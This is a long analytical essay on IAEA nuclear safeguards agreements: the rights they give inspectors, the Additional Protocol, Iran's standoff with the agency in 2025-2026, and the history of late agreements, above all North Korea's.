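The leverage also had limits. Under paragraph 2 of Article III, suppliers might have to stop selling nuclear fuel to countries without safeguards. Belgium repeatedly asked the United States to promise that its deliveries would continue if Euratom's talks with the IAEA failed, but the United States avoided giving a direct answer. A state could also threaten to stay out of the treaty only until it ratified, so the countries that had ratified early came to Vienna with a deadline to meet and much less to bargain with than West Germany or Italy.

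## What a safeguards agreement gives the inspectors

The 82 meetings in Vienna produced INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text that binds no one by itself. Most of its paragraphs begin "The Agreement should provide", and a state takes on duties only when it brings into force an agreement that replaces "should" with "shall". Iran's agreement, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the model almost clause by clause. The first 26 paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 contain the legal terms, and the rest describe what the state must report and where inspectors may go.

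### Rights with conditions attached

Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The right lets the IAEA insist on inspections that a government does not want, and the obligation means that the IAEA may not waive safeguards as a favour. In June 2026, Grossi told the Board that the agency could neither exercise its right nor effectively fulfil its obligations in Iran, except at one power station (IAEA, 2026).

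The paragraph covers all the material, whether or not the state has declared it. But the right to ensure that safeguards cover hidden material does not let inspectors search for it wherever they choose, and much of the document restricts what they may do.

Under paragraph 9, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector. The Director General proposes a name and the state has 30 days to answer, but it can still object to an inspector it has already accepted. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. In August 2025, Iran objected to two previously accepted inspectors who had taken some pages about the interior of its Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's office at the site. The agency had returned the pages in May and expressed regret. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic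 Republic of Iran* (2025), Director General Grossi called the decision unjustified, but under the agreement he could only propose other people.

Paragraph 5 addresses the old worry about industrial secrets by requiring the IAEA to take every precaution to protect them. The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, except the Board and those staff who need the information for their work. It may publish even a summary of a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned consent. A state can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and have the IAEA examine them there (paragraph 8). In return, the state grants the IAEA and its staff the legal immunities they need to do their work (paragraph 10).

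If a state stops cooperating, the Board has two main powers. Under paragraph 18, it can decide that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification and call on the state to take it without delay, even during a formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, it can find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, and report this to the UN Security Council. The Board can make this finding without proving diversion, but it must consider how much assurance inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

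Other disputes can go to three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides (paragraph 22). Neither side can block the process by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, because the other can then ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Findings under paragraph 19 are exempt from arbitration, so a state cannot use arbitration to delay a report to the Security Council.

The agreement enters into force when the IAEA receives the state's written notice that its own legal requirements have been met (paragraph 25). Once the Board has approved the text and both sides have signed, the state therefore decides when the agreement takes effect. Neither side can then amend it without the other's consent (paragraph 23). It lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT (paragraph 26) and has no separate exit clause.

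### Three kinds of inspection

| Kind | What triggers it | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad hoc | The state's first report on its material, later changes, or an international transfer | Any place where the first report, or inspections connected with it, indicate nuclear material; for transfers, the place the state has notified | A week, or 24 hours for transfers |
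| Routine | Regular checking of reports, records and material | Agreed "strategic points" and the state's records | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants and stores, a week for others; some visits without notice |
| Special | A state's report of a possible loss, or the IAEA's view that it has too little information | Further places, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |

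When Norland's agreement enters into force, its government sends the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors make *ad hoc* visits to check it. On these visits they may go to any location where the report shows material. Meanwhile, Norland and the IAEA work out the subsidiary arrangements, which specify the strategic points in each facility where inspectors can measure the material or watch it move. Once these points are fixed, inspectors on *routine* visits may go only to them, so they might see less of Norland's reactor building than they did before.

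At the permitted places, inspectors can examine records, measure the material themselves, take duplicate samples and use cameras and seals. They may not operate any equipment or give orders to the staff. Norland can send officials to accompany the inspectors, as long as the officials do not delay or hinder them.

INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of routine inspection. A facility with no more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material, in stock or passing through in a year, gets at most one routine inspection a year. Effective kilograms give more weight to material closer to weapons use, and for plutonium they are the same as ordinary kilograms. Norland's reactor would probably fall below the threshold if it is small. For a larger plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

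30 × √E,

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant that separates 900 kg of plutonium a year could receive up to 30 × 30 = 900 inspector-days, equivalent to three inspectors working 300 days each. Because of the square root, a plant with four times the throughput gets only twice the inspection. For smaller plants of this type, the maximum never falls below one and a half inspector-years. Each power reactor adds one sixth of an inspector-year, or fifty days, to the state's total.

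A *special* inspection exceeds the routine allowance, covers places beyond those agreed, or both. If the IAEA decides on its own that a state's information is inadequate, it must consult the state at once, and it obtains access to further locations "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board can demand access under paragraph 18. But no clause lets the inspectors enter over the state's objection. The IAEA has formally pressed for a special inspection against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

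### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors checked the declared material at the agreed points and found it in place. The secret programme became known only after the Gulf War of 1991.

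The Additional Protocol of 1997 was largely a response to this failure. It requires a state to tell the IAEA about places that may contain no nuclear material, such as factories that make enrichment equipment. The state must also admit inspectors to these places, under conditions that vary with the type of place. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice of this "complementary access", but can give as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They still have no general right to enter any building they choose in the country.

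A comprehensive safeguards agreement alone does not give inspectors this wider access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report of 4 June, describes how inspectors lost it in Iran. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and never brought it into force, but applied it until February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Since then, inspectors have had no complementary access in Iran, and the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

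Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule in its subsidiary arrangements that requires a state to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop this rule by itself. The original rule normally set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the building might already be nearly finished. The subsidiary arrangements, a third layer of documents below the treaty and the safeguards agreement, can therefore change when inspectors learn about a facility by years.

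### Can inspectors get their rights from anywhere else?

Inspectors have few, if any, rights in a non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the NPT but has no safeguards agreement. The government could invite them to look around, but it could also withdraw the invitation at any time.

India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, but inspectors have rights there under item-specific agreements. A right of entry therefore requires an agreement with the IAEA, but that agreement need not be comprehensive or connected with the NPT. The Additional Protocol is also an agreement between the state and the IAEA.

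The inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War are an exception. In April 1991 the Security Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to accept urgent on-site inspection and to hand over material usable in nuclear weapons. It asked the IAEA's Director General to carry out the nuclear inspections, with help from a special UN commission. Inspectors could search undeclared sites and remove or destroy what they found, which went far beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement. The legal basis for these powers was the UN Charter, under which member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

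Iraq arguably consented when it formally accepted resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire, but the Council did not treat that consent as the limit of the inspectors' powers. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph a convoy carrying enrichment equipment. In August, through resolution 707, the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wished to see, without requiring a new agreement with Iraq.

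Security Council mandates vary in strength. In 2015 the Council supported a nuclear deal that Iran had negotiated with six world powers by asking the IAEA to monitor Iran's commitments under it (resolution 2231, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). Resolution 1737, adopted in 2006, was more coercive. In it, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and to give the IAEA whatever access it requested to verify the suspension.

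IAEA inspectors have a right to enter a state only if it has agreed to this with the IAEA or the Security Council has ordered it to admit them, and only as far as the agreement or order allows. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states that join it to make such an agreement, but joining does not itself give inspectors a right to enter, and they can have that right in a state that has not joined.

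### One breach or two?

Some lawyers reject Joyner's view that a state can break its safeguards agreement without automatically breaching the NPT. Christopher Ford, an American lawyer who worked on treaty compliance at the State Department in the 2000s, held that breaking the agreement also breaches the treaty. The department takes the same position in its compliance reports, which treat Iran's concealment of nuclear work from the IAEA as a violation of both its safeguards agreement and Article III.

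The wording of the agreements does not settle the matter. Iran undertakes in Article 1 of its agreement to accept safeguards "pursuant to paragraph 1 of Article III of the Treaty." Ford's side can read this as Iran keeping a promise it had already made in the NPT, but Joyner's side can reply that one of the two promises would then be redundant.

Official statements are not much more help. The Board's resolution of June 2025 found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. It did not rule on whether Iran had also breached the NPT, which the Board has no authority to decide. The EU (2025) told the Board three months later that Iran's implementation of its safeguards obligations "stems from the NPT". That sounds like the broader view, but Joyner would also agree that Iran has a safeguards agreement because of the treaty.

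The dispute affects what the other NPT parties can do about a violation. On Ford's reading they could try to justify countermeasures of their own, while on Joyner's they have to act through the IAEA's Board or the Security Council. An awkward consequence of Ford's broader reading is that a state that sent an accounting report two weeks late would have violated the NPT.

The most defensible position is that only serious violations of a safeguards agreement also breach Article III. A government that keeps inspectors away from most of its enriched uranium is not accepting safeguards in any ordinary sense, and Joyner concedes nearly as much about serious violations. But breaching Article III as well as the agreement does not give inspectors any additional right to enter a building.

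### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, which entered into force in 1974, by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. It also found, under Article 19 of the agreement, that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. These findings came before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, so they did not concern access to bombed buildings.

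Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The IAEA stopped its inspections, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. Grossi replied in a statement to the Board that a national law can create obligations within the country but not for the agency (IAEA, 2025).

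In August Iran proposed that the IAEA request visits to undamaged facilities "on a case by case basis". For damaged ones, Iran would first send a report and then negotiate the next steps. These terms would have replaced the agency's standing right to inspect with separate permissions. Grossi offered to discuss practical procedures but insisted that the existing agreement could not be suspended.

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo. In another IAEA (2025) statement the next day, Grossi described it as a technical document on procedures for notifications and inspections, fully in line with the safeguards agreement. It covered every facility, and Iran was to report on the attacked sites and the material in them. By 19 November, according to Grossi's IAEA (2025) statement to the Board, inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged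 facilities in Tehran but none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent its report on them.

The Cairo understanding lasted ten weeks. On 28 September the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran, including 1737, came back into effect at the request of Britain, France and Germany. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran had said beforehand it would suspend the understanding if this happened. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran declared the understanding terminated the same day. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the United States and the three European governments for making the understanding useless.

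In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its fieldwork a second time. In early June it returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped the strikes of June 2025.

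### Is Iran entitled to refuse?

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, delivered to the Board on 9 September, Najafi (2026) argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible and had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The law of treaties can allow a state to suspend an obligation on either ground. Najafi pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors because of the danger. He also said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them.

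This defence is reasonable for the weeks of bombing and for buildings that may be unsafe to enter, but much weaker for the rest. A temporary impossibility justifies at most a temporary suspension, and inspectors did work at undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025. The fighting also does not obviously explain why Iran could not send a written account of what it knew about its uranium. Under paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153, if unusual circumstances require a state to restrict access for longer than usual, the state and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. The Cairo understanding looked like such an arrangement, and Iran ended it.

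Najafi's other argument was that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material, so the Board had no basis for finding Iran in violation. But a finding under paragraph 19 requires only that the IAEA cannot verify that no material was diverted. A state also violates its agreement if it withholds reports or access that it owes, even if it has diverted nothing. If the Board had to prove diversion first, a state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out.

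The Board has used nearly every power the agreement gives it. In June 2026 it repeated its finding under Article 19 and declared it "essential and urgent" for Iran to provide information and access. In the same resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), the Board stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend the agreement unilaterally. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

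The Board reported Iran to the Security Council fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report such findings, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), but the Board had repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to change course. The Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any resolution. Both countries also reject the return of the earlier Council resolutions, so the separate right of access under resolution 1737 is in dispute.

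By 19 November 2026, the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Four Western governments told the Board that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from going to the bombed sites. In his latest report, Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

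Iran could also end the agreement by leaving the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to pass such a law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). Three months after Iran gave notice, its comprehensive safeguards agreement would lapse under Article 26. Article 23 suspends safeguards under Iran's older IAEA agreements only while the comprehensive one is in force, so those safeguards could then resume if the older agreements are still valid. They would cover only the items those agreements name.

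## How late the agreements have been, and what the delay cost

Iran's safeguards agreement, which Iran and the IAEA are arguing about, has been in force since 1974, but many other NPT parties went decades without one. In 2000, thirty years after the NPT took effect, almost 30 percent of its non-nuclear-weapon states had no safeguards agreement under the treaty. By late 2026, only Equatorial Guinea still appeared to lack one.

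### The count since 1972

Some of the figures below are the IAEA's own. The rest are calculated by comparing when states joined the NPT with when their agreements entered into force, as recorded in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), a regularly updated status list.

| Date | Parties with no agreement in force | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
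| 1 March 1972 | At least 31 | Calculated |
| Spring 2000 | 54 | IAEA |
| End of 2005 | 36 | Calculated |
| End of 2010 | 17 | Calculated |
| July 2015 | 12 | Calculated |
| End of 2017 | 12 | IAEA |
| End of 2018 | 11 | IAEA |
| Late 2019 | 10 | IAEA |
| May 2023 | 4 | IAEA |
| End of 2024 | 3 | IAEA |
| Late 2026 | 1 | Inferred |

The 1972 figure is a minimum. At least forty non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the treaty by the time it entered into force, so their agreements were due by 1 March 1972. Only nine were in force that day, and seven of those had taken effect that day or the day before. Some governments evidently worked to the deadline, but most of the original parties missed it.

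Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, gave the figure of 54 states for 2000 in the IAEA's *Statement at Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*. A Czech delegate at the conference spoke of 55, according to the United Nations (2000) record of the debate, and *Final Document Issued by 2000 NPT Review Conference* (2000), on the Federation of American Scientists' website, lists 51 that had no agreement in force. The gap between 51 and 54 may come from how Albania, Colombia and Panama were counted. All three already had comprehensive agreements, but had not yet exchanged letters with the IAEA confirming that these met the requirements of the NPT.

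The 12 parties counted for July 2015 include the State of Palestine, which had joined the treaty that February. The IAEA's *Conclusion of safeguards agreements, additional protocols and small quantities protocols* (2015) omits it and so shows 11. The number fell faster from late 2019. It was ten when Rafael Grossi became Director General and three by October 2025, according to Okeke's *IAEA Statement* (2025), a speech to a UN General Assembly committee.

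Those three were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* also lists South Sudan as having no agreement, but it has not joined the NPT. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, notes that Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force in 2026. The IAEA country page for Equatorial Guinea, last updated in the spring of 2026, records no safeguards agreement. Equatorial Guinea is therefore the only NPT party left without one, though this is a deduction from these sources.

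### How late is late?

The due dates in the next table assume that each state opened talks on the last day the treaty allowed.

| State | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | In force | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 29 October 1969 | 1 March 1972 | 29 February 1972 | None |
| Iran | 2 February 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 15 May 1974 | 2 years |
| Syria | 24 September 1969 | 1 March 1972 | 18 May 1992 | 20 years |
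| Liberia | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 10 December 2018 | 46 years |
| Somalia | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 2026 | About 54 years |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1 November 1984 | 1 May 1986 | Not in force | More than 40 years |
| Guinea | 29 April 1985 | 29 October 1986 | 2026 | About 39 years |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 | Almost 5 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 October 1988 | 3 April 1990 | 13 January 2009 | 18 years |
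| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | 10 January 1993 | 16 September 1991 | None |

South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT, and it had a far larger nuclear industry than most of the states in the table. Its agreement still took effect in under ten weeks. A complicated nuclear programme therefore need not cause a long delay, at least when the government wants the agreement and a standard text exists.

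The IAEA draws no safeguards conclusion about a state with no agreement. ElBaradei called an agreement in force a "sine qua non" for verification, whether or not the state is known to have any nuclear activities. He also said that the parties without one were not complying with the treaty. But the lack of a conclusion does not mean that the state is suspected of having a weapons programme, and it does not distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones. In 1990 the IAEA could not give assurances under the NPT about either North Korea, which was running a reactor suited to making plutonium, or the Seychelles, which had no reactor.

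### Why states were late

Most of the late states had very little to inspect. Small quantities protocols are a rough indicator of this, since only such states can get them. Of the 51 states listed at the 2000 conference, at least 46 later had such a protocol or had one approved or signed. The exceptions in the IAEA's lists are Botswana, Georgia, the Marshall Islands, Niger and Turkmenistan.

A few of these states did have uranium that was relevant to safeguards. Niger joined the NPT in 1992 and brought its agreement into force in 2005, and it was a major uranium producer throughout. Gabon also mined uranium, though its mines had closed by the time its agreement took effect in 2010. Mined uranium is a low priority for inspectors, but an agreement would have required both countries to report some of their exports. Georgia is a more worrying case. When it joined in 1994, it had a closed research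 reactor near Tbilisi and several kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The uranium was moved to Scotland for safekeeping in 1998, five years before Georgia's agreement entered into force.

A government with no reactor has little reason to hurry. Its officials have to find someone who understands the text, persuade a ministry to take responsibility for it and perhaps get time in parliament, even though inspectors may rarely come under the agreement. Weak administration makes this harder. Somalia had no effective central government for about two decades after 1991, and Liberia went through two civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Both had already been in breach for more than fifteen years before the fighting began, so war explains only part of their delay.

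Ratification was a separate obstacle. Of the 11 parties without an agreement in force on the 2015 status list, six had already signed one but still had to complete the domestic process for bringing it into force. Cabo Verde took 17 years from signature to entry into force, Timor-Leste about 15, and Benin and Guinea about 14 each. Signing first gave them little advantage. Liberia, Eritrea and São Tomé and Príncipe had not signed by July 2015, yet all three had agreements in force before Guinea did.

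Equatorial Guinea did not sign the safeguards agreement that the Board approved for it on 13 June 1986, only six weeks after the deadline. The 2023 list still showed that text as approved but unsigned, and the Board approved a new version between July 2024 and June 2025. On 15 October 2026 the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *Guinea Ecuatorial aboga por el desarme global* (2026) reported that the country's UN ambassador had met the IAEA's New York office to discuss future cooperation and the steps towards joining the agency. A country can have a safeguards agreement without being a member of the IAEA, so membership need not delay this one.

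Equatorial Guinea may not remain a trivial case. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the country has signed a memorandum with Russia on civilian nuclear cooperation, with working groups to look at nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. A reactor is still a long way off, and under Article III Russia could not supply one without safeguards on the material in it. But a state that has nothing to inspect when it misses its deadline can acquire nuclear material later.

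Other delays were deliberate. Euratom's members used theirs to get better terms, though they did most of their bargaining before ratifying the NPT. North Korea bargained after joining, and was probably also hiding something. Outsiders cannot easily tell bargaining from concealment, because a government that wants to conceal a programme will usually say it has political objections to the agreement.

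The IAEA's 2025 report on its efforts to help late states describes visits, events and consultations, but does not give any government's reasons for delay, so the causes have to be inferred from signature dates, whether the state had nuclear material, and what was happening in the country. This works fairly well for the group as a whole, but involves a lot of guesswork for a particular state, such as Saudi Arabia.

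### How the list became shorter

The IAEA made agreements easier to conclude by offering standard texts. From 1974, a small state could adopt the model safeguards agreement and a standard small quantities protocol with almost nothing to negotiate. The protocol also spared the state most of the work of carrying out the agreement.

Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 sets the limits for qualifying, which include one kilogram of plutonium, with a weighted allowance for enriched uranium, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Under the original protocol, a state also lost its exemption once it had nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. These limits are low by the standards of the nuclear industry, but the IAEA considers ten tonnes of natural uranium enough that a state might be able to make a bomb after further processing.

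In 2000 the IAEA's General Conference proposed a plan of action to get agreements concluded faster. The plan was for the Director General to step up efforts to conclude them, especially with states that had substantial nuclear activities, and for the IAEA and its members to provide technical help. The agency still works this way. Between July 2024 and June 2025 its staff visited Sierra Leone, took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands, and met diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna.

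How much the outreach achieved is unclear. According to ElBaradei, 28 parties brought agreements into force between the beginning of 1995 and the spring of 2000, before the plan existed. Of the 54 that remained, only 19 had dropped off the list by the end of 2005. The plan may still have helped, since the states left in 2000 were presumably the harder cases, and another 20 of them had dropped off by the end of 2010. The standard texts probably mattered more than the outreach, since nearly all of these states used them.

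Because of the original small quantities protocol, the number of comprehensive safeguards agreements in force overstated how much the IAEA could verify. Even with an agreement in force, the protocol suspended the state's duty to send a first report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out inspections. In practice, the IAEA had to rely on the government to announce that the state no longer qualified for the protocol.

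In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system. It approved a revised text that restores the first report and the right to inspect, and made it unavailable to states with an existing or planned nuclear facility. But the Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each had to agree to an exchange of letters, so the IAEA again had to wait for individual governments.

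Excluding overseas territories, 41 states still had the original protocol in July 2015, 22 in May 2023 and 13 by June 2025. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol from 2009 until 2024, while it was building a small research reactor in Riyadh. The protocol would have ended when nuclear material entered that reactor. Until then, the IAEA had no right to routine or ad hoc inspections in the country, although Saudi leaders had talked openly about getting a bomb if Iran did.

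The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states with the original text. At the end of 2024, 15 states had that text and another three had no agreement. Counting only missing agreements therefore leaves out 15 of the 18 non-nuclear-weapon states about which the IAEA could draw no conclusion.

### North Korea joins and waits

When North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, it had two reactors at Yongbyon. The older one was a small research reactor from the Soviet Union, which inspectors could visit under an item-specific safeguards agreement in place since 1977. That agreement did not cover the newer reactor, which North Korea had built itself. The newer reactor used natural uranium fuel and graphite, a combination well suited to producing plutonium, and began regular operation in 1986.

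The Soviet Union had offered to sell North Korea nuclear power stations and pressed it to join the NPT. The treaty required North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement to be in force by 12 June 1987.

The IAEA contributed to the first part of the delay. According to later accounts of the talks, it sent North Korea the model for item-specific agreements instead of the one based on INFCIRC/153. By the time the agency corrected the mistake, the eighteen months were nearly over. It then allowed North Korea another eighteen months, until December 1988.

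The IAEA probably lacked the authority to do this, because North Korea owed its obligation to the other NPT parties and the treaty has no clause for extensions. In practice, nobody insisted on the original date. The error gives North Korea a fair excuse for missing the 1987 deadline, but not for the three years and four months of delay after the second deadline.

During those years North Korea attached political conditions to accepting safeguards. It wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea, promise not to use such weapons against the North, and end Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise with the South. North Korea's leaders had some reason to feel threatened, since American nuclear weapons had been in the South for decades. But the treaty does not make safeguards depend on the behaviour of other states.

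Most of the conditions were met, at least in part, within a few months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its land-based short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. In December the South Korean president declared there were none left in his country, and the two Koreas agreed on a joint declaration against nuclear weapons on the peninsula. The United States and South Korea also called off Team Spirit for 1992. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992, and it entered into force on 10 April.

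This sequence suggests that bargaining was a real cause of the delay, not just a pretext. It does not rule out concealment as a motive, because North Korea ran its reactor throughout, and each year without inspectors gave it time to separate plutonium and clean up afterwards.

### What the inspectors found

North Korea sent its first report on 4 May 1992, nearly four weeks before it was due. It declared seven sites and about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. It said its scientists had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in 1990.

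The IAEA carried out six ad hoc inspections between May 1992 and early 1993. Its inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory where the work had taken place. The samples let them estimate when someone had last separated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation in years is approximately

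t = ln(1 + R) / 0.048.

A ratio of 0.1 would mean that about two years had passed. The samples indicated work in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they should have given one date if all the plutonium had come from one experiment in 1990. The composition of the plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same experiment.

The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and so perhaps in much larger amounts. Its analysts could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms, which depended on how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor, particularly during a temporary shutdown in 1989.

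American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like nuclear waste stores, one of them apparently disguised. Samples from them could have helped settle the question. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme and that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from a hostile country.

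The second objection raised a question of fairness, because the IAEA had no satellites of its own and depended on what the United States chose to show it. But the agency had found the discrepancies through its own samples, and the photographs only suggested where to look next. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to accept the inspection. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing the resumption of Team Spirit and the demand for the special inspection. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

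### From one day's notice to a bomb

On 11 June 1993, a day before its three months' notice of withdrawal ended, North Korea suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States. It accepted ordinary inspections of the seven declared sites but not the special inspection.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods for measurements that could have shown whether they were the original fuel from 1986 or replacements, and so how much fuel was missing. North Korea mixed up the rods' positions while removing them, and the agency lost its best chance to reconstruct the reactor's history. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, though its safeguards agreement stayed in force.

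Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States on 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until shortly before the delivery of key parts for those reactors. ElBaradei therefore had little progress to report in 2000, when the IAEA still could not verify that North Korea's first report, received eight years earlier, was correct and complete.

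The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never collectively decided whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The IAEA's 2023 status list still shows North Korea's safeguards agreement as in force, and in 2025 Okeke told the UN committee that the agency was ready to return if North Korea asked.

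### How much harm did the delay do?

North Korea's delay left the IAEA without a record of the years that mattered most. If the agreement had entered into force in June 1987, North Korea would have had to report on its new reactor by the end of July, about a year after the reactor began running. Inspectors could have counted the fuel and installed cameras before the 1989 shutdown and all three suspected rounds of plutonium separation. They would then have had to reconstruct far less from traces on laboratory surfaces.

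American intelligence agencies later judged that North Korea might have separated enough plutonium in this period for one or two bombs. But the delay was not the only cause of what followed. The 8,000 rods unloaded in 1994 held considerably more plutonium, and North Korea separated most of it in 2003, after it had expelled the inspectors and when its safeguards agreement was more than ten years old. The late agreement also did some good, because the 1992 inspections exposed the false declaration.

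Even a timely agreement might have been of limited use. North Korea could have left the separation laboratory off its first report, or refused access in 1988 as it did in 1993. Iraq's agreement entered into force on time, but Iraq ran its secret enrichment programme at Tuwaitha anyway.

Lateness is also a poor predictor of cheating. Of the five best-known violators of comprehensive safeguards agreements, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria were late and Iraq was on time. But at least 31 of the treaty's 40 original parties were late as well, and five violators are too few to show that late states are more dangerous than others.

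The raw count is even less useful as a measure of danger. The 54 parties without an agreement in 2000 probably posed a much smaller risk than North Korea alone did in 1990, because hardly any of them could have made weapons material. A count weighted toward states with reactors, enrichment plants or separated plutonium would have been close to zero for most of the past twenty years. In most late states, the delay left a gap in the IAEA's knowledge and set a bad example, but nobody has shown that it led to a weapon.

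But the evidence that these states had nothing to inspect comes mostly from their own governments, their suppliers and foreign intelligence, because the IAEA had no right to check. For the Seychelles or Micronesia this hardly matters. In North Korea in the late 1980s, outsiders could see a reactor in satellite photographs but not how much plutonium had come out of it. If a treaty leaves inspection to a later agreement, its members therefore have to use other sources to identify which late states need urgent attention. That would be even harder in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

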